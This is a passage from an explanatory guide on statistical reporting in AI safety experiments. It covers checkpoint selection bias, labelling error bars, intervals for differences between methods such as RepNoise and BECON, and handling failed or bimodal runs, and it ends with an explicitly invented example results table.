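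The last column shows that if researchers choose the best checkpoint separately for every seed, the noise in the scores also shrinks, so the method looks both safer and more consistent than it is. Running more seeds doesn't remove this bias, because it affects every seed's score.

Checkpoints from one run usually answer the same prompts, so their errors tend to be correlated, which reduces the bias. If two checkpoints' errors have a correlation of 0.75, for example, the bias is half as large as it would be if the errors were independent.

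Verma reports that one checkpoint of a question-answering agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 66.7% on about 36 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, but 55.6% on a 500-question test (general machine-learning evidence). On 36 questions, that is the difference between 24 and 20 correct answers. The standard error of the small test is about 8.3 points, so the drop is about 1.3 standard errors, roughly what selecting the best of five to ten equally good checkpoints would produce. Differences in the test set-up may also explain part of the drop, since Verma reports that two later 500-question evaluations of the same model gave different averages over several datasets, about 31% and 23%.

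The bias can also favour some methods over others. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, compares each run's best checkpoint with the average of its last five. Across nine tasks, using the best checkpoint raised the success rates of four training methods by 5.5, 6.1, 8.7 and 13.6 points. DEAS, which gained the most, trailed the next-weakest method by 9.5 points on the last-five average and by 4.6 points on best checkpoints.

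Part of that difference comes from DEAS declining during training. On one task, its runs peaked at an average of 97.0% and ended at 27.2%. Readers can't separate such a decline from selection bias in a best-checkpoint score without a fresh test of the chosen checkpoint.

Selecting prompts can bias results, as selecting checkpoints can. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues chose their eight best-known questions partly because the answers were interesting. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

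### Choosing the checkpoint fairly

Researchers should use one rule to choose the checkpoint for all methods and seeds, and any data used for that choice should be separate from the main test set. The simplest rule is to use the final checkpoint, which needs no extra data. If the method includes early stopping, the researcher sets aside validation prompts or images, chooses a checkpoint with them, and tests only that checkpoint on the main test set.

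Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. That checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images themselves. Using separate data removed the selection bias and lowered the score by only 0.2 points. The small difference also shows that selection bias explains little of the 8-point decline on CIFAR-10.

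The same rule has to apply to the baseline. If researchers choose among ten checkpoints for the new method, they must also choose among ten for the baseline, using the same validation data. For a language model, the validation prompts should differ in substance from the test prompts. If both sets contain rewordings of the same harmful request, some of the luck in choosing a checkpoint will carry over to the test results.

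Researchers who pick a checkpoint without a rule fixed in advance can at least say so. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning run whose score on 81 validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The paper states that the step-25 checkpoint scored highest of ten, that there was no stopping rule beforehand, and that the scores on those prompts are not independent confirmation. Testing the checkpoint on new prompts would have provided that confirmation without any more training.

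## How should the mean and spread across seeds be reported?

A safety paper should report the score of every run, the mean, a labelled measure of spread, and a 95% interval for the difference between the methods it compares. With three to five runs, the individual scores take up little space, and readers can calculate everything else from them. An unlabelled "±" is ambiguous because the number after it could be any of several quantities, some more than four times as large as others.

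### Four ways to show the same three runs

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares defences that make a released model harder to retrain for harmful purposes. The paper's own method, BECON, makes fine-tuning on harmful data progress slowly. An earlier method, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise.

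In one test, they protected Llama-2-7B with each method, fine-tuned it on harmful data for 20 epochs, and measured the share of 699 malicious questions that it answered harmfully. Across three seeds, RepNoise scored 15.74%, 44.35% and 36.91%, and BECON scored 27.47%, 24.61% and 24.57%. The table summarises these scores in four ways.

| Summary | RepNoise (%) | BECON (%) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
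| Mean ± standard deviation | 32.3 ± 14.8 | 25.6 ± 1.7 | How far single runs lie from their mean |
| Mean ± standard error | 32.3 ± 8.6 | 25.6 ± 1.0 | How far this mean typically lies from the true mean |
| Mean ± half of the 95% t-interval | 32.3 ± 36.9 | 25.6 ± 4.1 | A plausible range for the true mean |
| Lowest to highest | 15.7 to 44.4 | 24.6 to 27.5 | The runs that the researchers happened to get |

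The standard deviation suits a developer who will train once and wants to know how much the result might differ from the average, while the t-interval suits a claim about a method's average. The standard error gives the shortest bars, but it's easy to misread with few runs. The next table shows how often each kind of bar would contain the true mean if results followed a bell curve, and gives the half-width of the t-interval as a multiple of the standard deviation.

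| Runs | Half-width of 95% t-interval | ± standard error contains true mean | ± standard deviation contains true mean | Lowest to highest contains true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 standard deviations | 58% | 77% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 63% | 91% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 66% | 99% | over 99% |

With three runs, a reader who mistakes an error bar of one standard deviation for a 95% confidence interval will think the mean is about two and a half times as precise as it is.

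The minimum-to-maximum range has the advantage of showing the worst run. Fraser and colleagues use it for their five fine-tuning seeds and plot repeated tests of a single model in a separate figure, so readers can tell the two kinds of variation apart. The range is also easy to interpret for anyone about to train another model, because a new run from the same procedure has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being worse than the worst of n earlier runs, or one in four after three runs.

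However, the range grows as runs are added. On average it covers 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 2.3 with five and 3.1 with ten, so ranges from different numbers of runs aren't comparable. Best scores also depend on the number of runs, so they aren't comparable either. Mao, Yu and colleagues plot the best run under each of two kinds of reward, with four seeds for one kind and eight for the other. Even if the two kinds were equally good, the best of eight runs would beat the best of four by about 0.4 standard deviations on average.

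### Why "±" needs a label

Nguyen and colleagues label 32.33 ± 14.84 as a mean and standard deviation. Without the label, a reader who took 14.84 for a standard error would infer a standard deviation of 25.7, and one who took it for half the width of a 95% confidence interval would infer 6.0.

Zhou and colleagues instead report the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Their variance of 12.83 for accuracy on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and their variance of 0.07 on another task corresponds to 0.26 points. Squaring makes standard deviations above 1 look larger and those below 1 look smaller.

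A reported margin of error may also leave out variation between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that the margin usually quoted for a benchmark like theirs, ±3.4 points for 1,000 items, accounts only for variation from the choice of items. The standard deviation across their three training seeds was 4.4 points.

A label should therefore include the quantity, the number of runs and what changed between them, such as "mean ± standard deviation over five post-training seeds". It should also specify whether the standard deviation was calculated using n − 1 or n as the divisor. Some software uses n by default, which makes the standard deviation 18% smaller with three runs.

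### RepNoise against BECON

RepNoise did better on the first seed and BECON on the other two. BECON's mean harmfulness was 6.8 points lower, and Nguyen and colleagues describe it as the less harmful method at this setting. Readers need an interval for the difference to judge whether the data support that ranking.

Welch's interval, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, is

difference ± t × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

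where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs. Here the square root is √(14.84²/3 + 1.66²/3), or 8.6 points. The multiplier t depends on how well the runs pin down the two spreads. Almost all the uncertainty comes from three RepNoise runs, so t is 4.2, close to its value for a single group of three. The interval for RepNoise's harmfulness minus BECON's is therefore 6.8 ± 36.3, or roughly −30 to +43 points. The data don't establish which method has the lower mean.

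Nguyen and colleagues repeated one other setting, with a higher learning rate for the attack. RepNoise scored 9.63%, 46.21% and 42.20%, and BECON scored 34.33%, 33.05% and 32.90%. The means are less than a point apart, and Nguyen and colleagues call the methods comparable. But the interval for the difference in means, roughly −50 to +49 points, is also compatible with a very large difference in either direction.

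They first tested every setting with one seed, then repeated these two settings because RepNoise had won there. Those first scores were probably lucky for RepNoise, but they are included in its three-run means. Using only the two new seeds at 20 epochs, BECON's lead grows from 6.8 to 16.0 points, but with two runs per method the interval is even wider, about −31 to +63. It would have been fairer to repeat some of BECON's wins as well, or to exclude the first seed.

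There is better evidence that RepNoise is less consistent. A standard test for a difference in variance, which assumes that results follow a bell curve, gives p-values of about 0.025 and 0.003 at the two settings. The choice of settings weakens this evidence, because picking cases where RepNoise's first score was unusually low also exaggerates its spread.

These calculations are possible only because the paper reports more than the means. For its main comparisons, which average three seeds, it reports only the means. In one of them, harmfulness is 2.48% for BECON and 2.19% for Booster, another defence. Without the spread, readers can't tell whether the 0.29-point difference is more than seed noise.

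When researchers add seeds to a published single-run result, they can also report where the original run ranks among the new ones. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) does this for a control experiment in which the seed determined which randomly selected parts of a model were switched off, so it was not a training seed. The original value was the median in one model. In another it was 36.05%, the highest of nine, and the other eight averaged 8%.

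Calculating an interval for the difference also guards against overinterpreting a reversal. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained a small language model to choose the right software function for a user's request (general machine-learning evidence). Adding descriptions of the functions to the prompt seemed to raise accuracy by 3.78 points in a single-run comparison that used different test data for the two prompts. With the same data and three seeds each, the descriptions lowered mean accuracy by 2.70 points, which they describe as a reversal. Their standard deviations of 6.3 and 10.9 points give an interval of about −25 to +20 points for that change, so there is little support for either an increase or a decrease.

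### Tools from reinforcement learning

Agarwal and colleagues developed reporting methods for reinforcement learning, where researchers often train each algorithm three to ten times on many tasks. Their main case is Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with a short training period. They trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

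Papers on this benchmark usually averaged an algorithm's runs on each game and reported the median over the games. These medians varied so much that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs per game, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers considered enough. Detecting a 25% improvement with the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For one algorithm, the expected medians with 5 and 100 runs differed by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead over a competitor.

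Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Extreme scores can't dominate it, and it gives much narrower intervals than the median.

They calculate the intervals with a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game separately, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with repeats allowed.
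2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

To check the method, they drew 10,000 small sets of runs from 200 runs of one algorithm and counted how often the 95% interval contained the value for all 200. With ten runs per game, the intervals contained that value about 95% of the time, as claimed. With three runs per game, the intervals contained it less often.

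The bootstrap does much worse with only three runs that give one score each, the usual case in safety papers. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three scores from three with replacement, including one that repeats the lowest score three times and one that repeats the highest. Each of these has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval is the full range from lowest to highest. For results that follow a bell curve, that range contains the true mean only 75% of the time. The method works on Atari because three runs on each of 26 games provide 78 scores.

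### Which of these tools suit safety measures

The interquartile mean is a poor headline figure for safety because it discards the worst runs, which matter most. If four runs fulfil 5%, 5%, 5% and 60% of harmful requests, their mean is 18.75% but their interquartile mean is 5%. It can also hide the worst categories of harm when researchers pool categories, since those may all fall in the discarded quarter. The interquartile mean is more useful for showing that a defence hasn't damaged a model's abilities across many benchmarks, where one unusual result shouldn't determine the conclusion.

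Several of Agarwal and colleagues' other suggestions transfer better:

- **The score distribution** is a curve that gives the share of runs above each possible score. For harmfulness, a reader could see how many runs exceeded 10%, 20% or 50%. With only a few runs of one measure, a list of scores or a plot with one dot per run does the same job.
- **The probability of improvement** is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. At 20 epochs, BECON was less harmful than RepNoise in six of the nine possible pairs. This figure ignores how large the differences are, so it belongs beside the mean.
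- **The optimality gap** is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target. A safety version would average the amount by which runs exceed an acceptable harmfulness rate, and count runs below the limit as zero. With a limit of 25%, RepNoise's average excess is 10.4 points and BECON's is 0.8. Researchers have to set the limit before they see the results.

The stratified bootstrap suits a safety study that covers many combinations of model and dataset, each with several runs. Its interval applies only to those combinations, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on a new base model.

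Agarwal and colleagues also prefer intervals to significance tests. They ask researchers to publish the score of every run, as they did themselves. They warn that agreeing on fixed seeds doesn't solve the problem, because those seeds may happen to favour one algorithm.

### Rates near 0% or 100%

A symmetric interval can include impossible values. The RepNoise t-interval above runs from about −5% to 69%. Nguyen and colleagues report that a version of BECON with only one of its two components had a harmfulness of 3.62%, with a standard deviation of 1.47 points over three seeds, which gives an interval from just below 0% to 7.3%. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, warns against out-of-range error bars in its author checklist and asks authors to say whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

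If the t-interval for a rate extends below zero, it is better to recalculate it using log-odds than to cut it off at zero, which hides the problem without fixing it. This means converting each rate p to ln(p/(1 − p)), calculating the mean and t-interval on that scale, and converting the results back to rates. For runs with harmfulness rates of 1%, 2% and 6%, the ordinary interval is −3.6% to 9.6%, and the converted one is 0.2% to 19%. The converted interval is appropriately lopsided, because these rates have much more room to rise than to fall. The mean log-odds converts back to 2.3%, while the ordinary mean is 3%, so the paper should print both the ordinary mean and the method used to calculate the interval.

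Log-odds are undefined for a rate of zero. A common remedy is to add half an answer to both the harmful and the harmless counts. If no run produces a harmful answer, the standard deviation across runs is also zero, which wrongly suggests that the result is certain. It is clearer to report the counts, such as "0 of 440 in each of three runs". For each of those models, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers to similar prompts is about 0.7%.

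Reporting counts also keeps readers from making too much of tiny differences. Before any attack, average harmfulness was 0.67% for the BECON models and 0.81% for the models with ordinary safety training, a difference of about one answer per model on 699 questions.

### Runs that fall into two groups

When some runs succeed and others fail, the standard deviation is as misleading as the mean. Sumit and colleagues trained their small model with several forms of distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's answers. For one form, mean accuracy over three seeds was 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 48.7 points. One run scored 0.9% and the other two averaged about 85%, so no run was near the mean. One standard deviation above the mean is 105.8%, which is an impossible accuracy.

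*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes reporting both the share of runs that succeed and the average score of those runs in such cases. For Sumit and colleagues' method, that would be "two of three runs trained normally, with a mean accuracy of 85%". The share needs its own interval, because one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

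Researchers should fix the line between success and failure in advance. Sumit and colleagues count a run as collapsed if its accuracy is below 55%. Another of their methods scored 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%, which makes two collapses out of five. A threshold of 65% would also count the 62.2% run, which doesn't clearly belong to either group. Reporting all five scores lets readers judge the results without relying on the threshold.

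A single run can also produce almost all of an average gain. In Mao, Yu and colleagues' experiment with saved answers, one group of 16 models started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 4.5 points on average. One of them finished at 80.0%, so the other 15 must have gained less than half a point on average.

### Failed runs

Researchers should count the runs that finished and also check that the finished models work, because a broken model can score perfectly on a safety test.

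The run with 0.9% accuracy shows how this could happen. The model wrote plausible reasoning but stopped before naming a function, so 107 of its 110 wrong answers contained no choice. Yet it got a perfect score for consistency, which measured whether it gave the same answer to different wordings of a request. Similarly, a language model that stopped before writing anything harmful would have a harmfulness rate near zero. Printing each run's score on ordinary tasks beside its harmfulness rate makes such a failure visible.

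If the researchers leave a failed run out of the mean, they should print the mean with it as well.

### Many comparisons

A table with many methods, attacks and datasets has many chances for a lucky result. Sumit and colleagues compared eight methods and got a different ranking with each seed. Many papers highlight the best score in each column, which gives a lucky run the same emphasis as a clear win.

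Researchers who don't name one main comparison in advance should widen their intervals using the Bonferroni correction. For five comparisons, that means 99% intervals instead of 95%. The half-width for one method's mean then rises from 2.48 to 5.73 standard deviations with three runs, but only from 1.24 to 2.06 with five, so studies with several main measures benefit greatly from the two extra runs.

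They should also list which results they repeated and why. On the first seed, RepNoise beat BECON at four attack settings, and Nguyen and colleagues repeated only two of them. In the other two, RepNoise was ahead after 50 epochs (43.35% against 50.21%) and at one of the higher learning rates (52.36% against 54.79%). Those two results, and BECON's wins over RepNoise in the same tables, still rest on one seed.

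In their checklist, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the breadth of their experiments is sufficient evidence of statistical significance, and add that most of the main results average three seeds. Breadth helps show that a result isn't peculiar to one dataset. But if many attacks start from the same protected model, one lucky training run can improve the results against all of them.

### Prompts and runs in one interval

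A claim about how a method performs on harmful requests in general has two sources of uncertainty, the variation between training runs and the choice of prompts. An interval can cover both only if the calculation treats them separately.

Pooling the answers from all seeds and treating them as independent makes the uncertainty look too small. Three RepNoise models answered 699 questions each, and pooling their 2,097 answers gives a harmfulness of 32.3% ± 2.0 points, an interval that contains none of the three runs' scores. The same calculation for BECON gives 25.6% ± 1.9 points, so the two methods would appear clearly different even though the data are not enough to distinguish them.

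A simple alternative is to calculate a margin for each source and combine them:

total margin ≈ √(run margin² + prompt margin²)

The run margin is the half-width of the t-interval across runs, and the prompt margin is the usual margin for a proportion, based on the number of different prompts. In Fraser and colleagues' widest case, the standard deviation over five runs is about 4 points, which gives a run margin of 5.0 points. The prompt margin for 440 prompts is at most 3.9 points, and the combined margin is about 6.3 points.

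This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because randomness in the models' answers is counted in both margins. The prompt margin for a difference between two methods should be calculated from the differences on each prompt, averaged over runs. Prompt difficulty that affects both methods equally then cancels out, so the margin is usually smaller.

A bootstrap can also cover both sources if each round draws runs and prompts at random and uses the same drawn prompts for every run. With three runs, it has the weakness described above, so the formula is safer. If the paper claims only that a method works on one fixed benchmark, the run margin is enough and should be labeled as a run margin.

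### A model results table

The following table shows how a study with three seeds per method could present its results. All the numbers are invented. The researchers compare a new form of safety training with the standard one, using 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones.

| Measure and method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (%), standard | 31.2 | 28.6 | 33.4 | 31.1 | 2.4 | 33.4 |
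| Harmfulness (%), new | 17.8 | 15.2 | 21.6 | 18.2 | 3.2 | 21.6 |
| Over-refusal (%), standard | 8.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| Over-refusal (%), new | 10.0 | 16.4 | 11.6 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 16.4 |

The differences go in a second table, with their intervals.

| New method minus standard | Difference (points) | 95% Welch interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (main measure) | −12.9 | −19.5 to −6.2 |
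| Over-refusal | +2.9 | −4.2 to +10.0 |

The accompanying text could read:

> We trained each method with post-training seeds 1, 2 and 3, which we chose before training. The seed changed the order of the examples and the initial adapter weights; the base model, training data and test prompts were the same for every run. All six runs finished, and we tested the final checkpoint of each at temperature 0. The new method lowered harmfulness by 12.9 points (95% Welch interval 6.2 to 19.5, which accounts for variation across training seeds but not the choice of prompts), and its worst run fulfilled 21.6% of harmful requests. Over-refusal rose by 2.9 points (−4.2 to +10.0), so we can't rule out a substantial increase.

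The interval for over-refusal matters as much as the headline result, because a rise of 10 points would double the rate.
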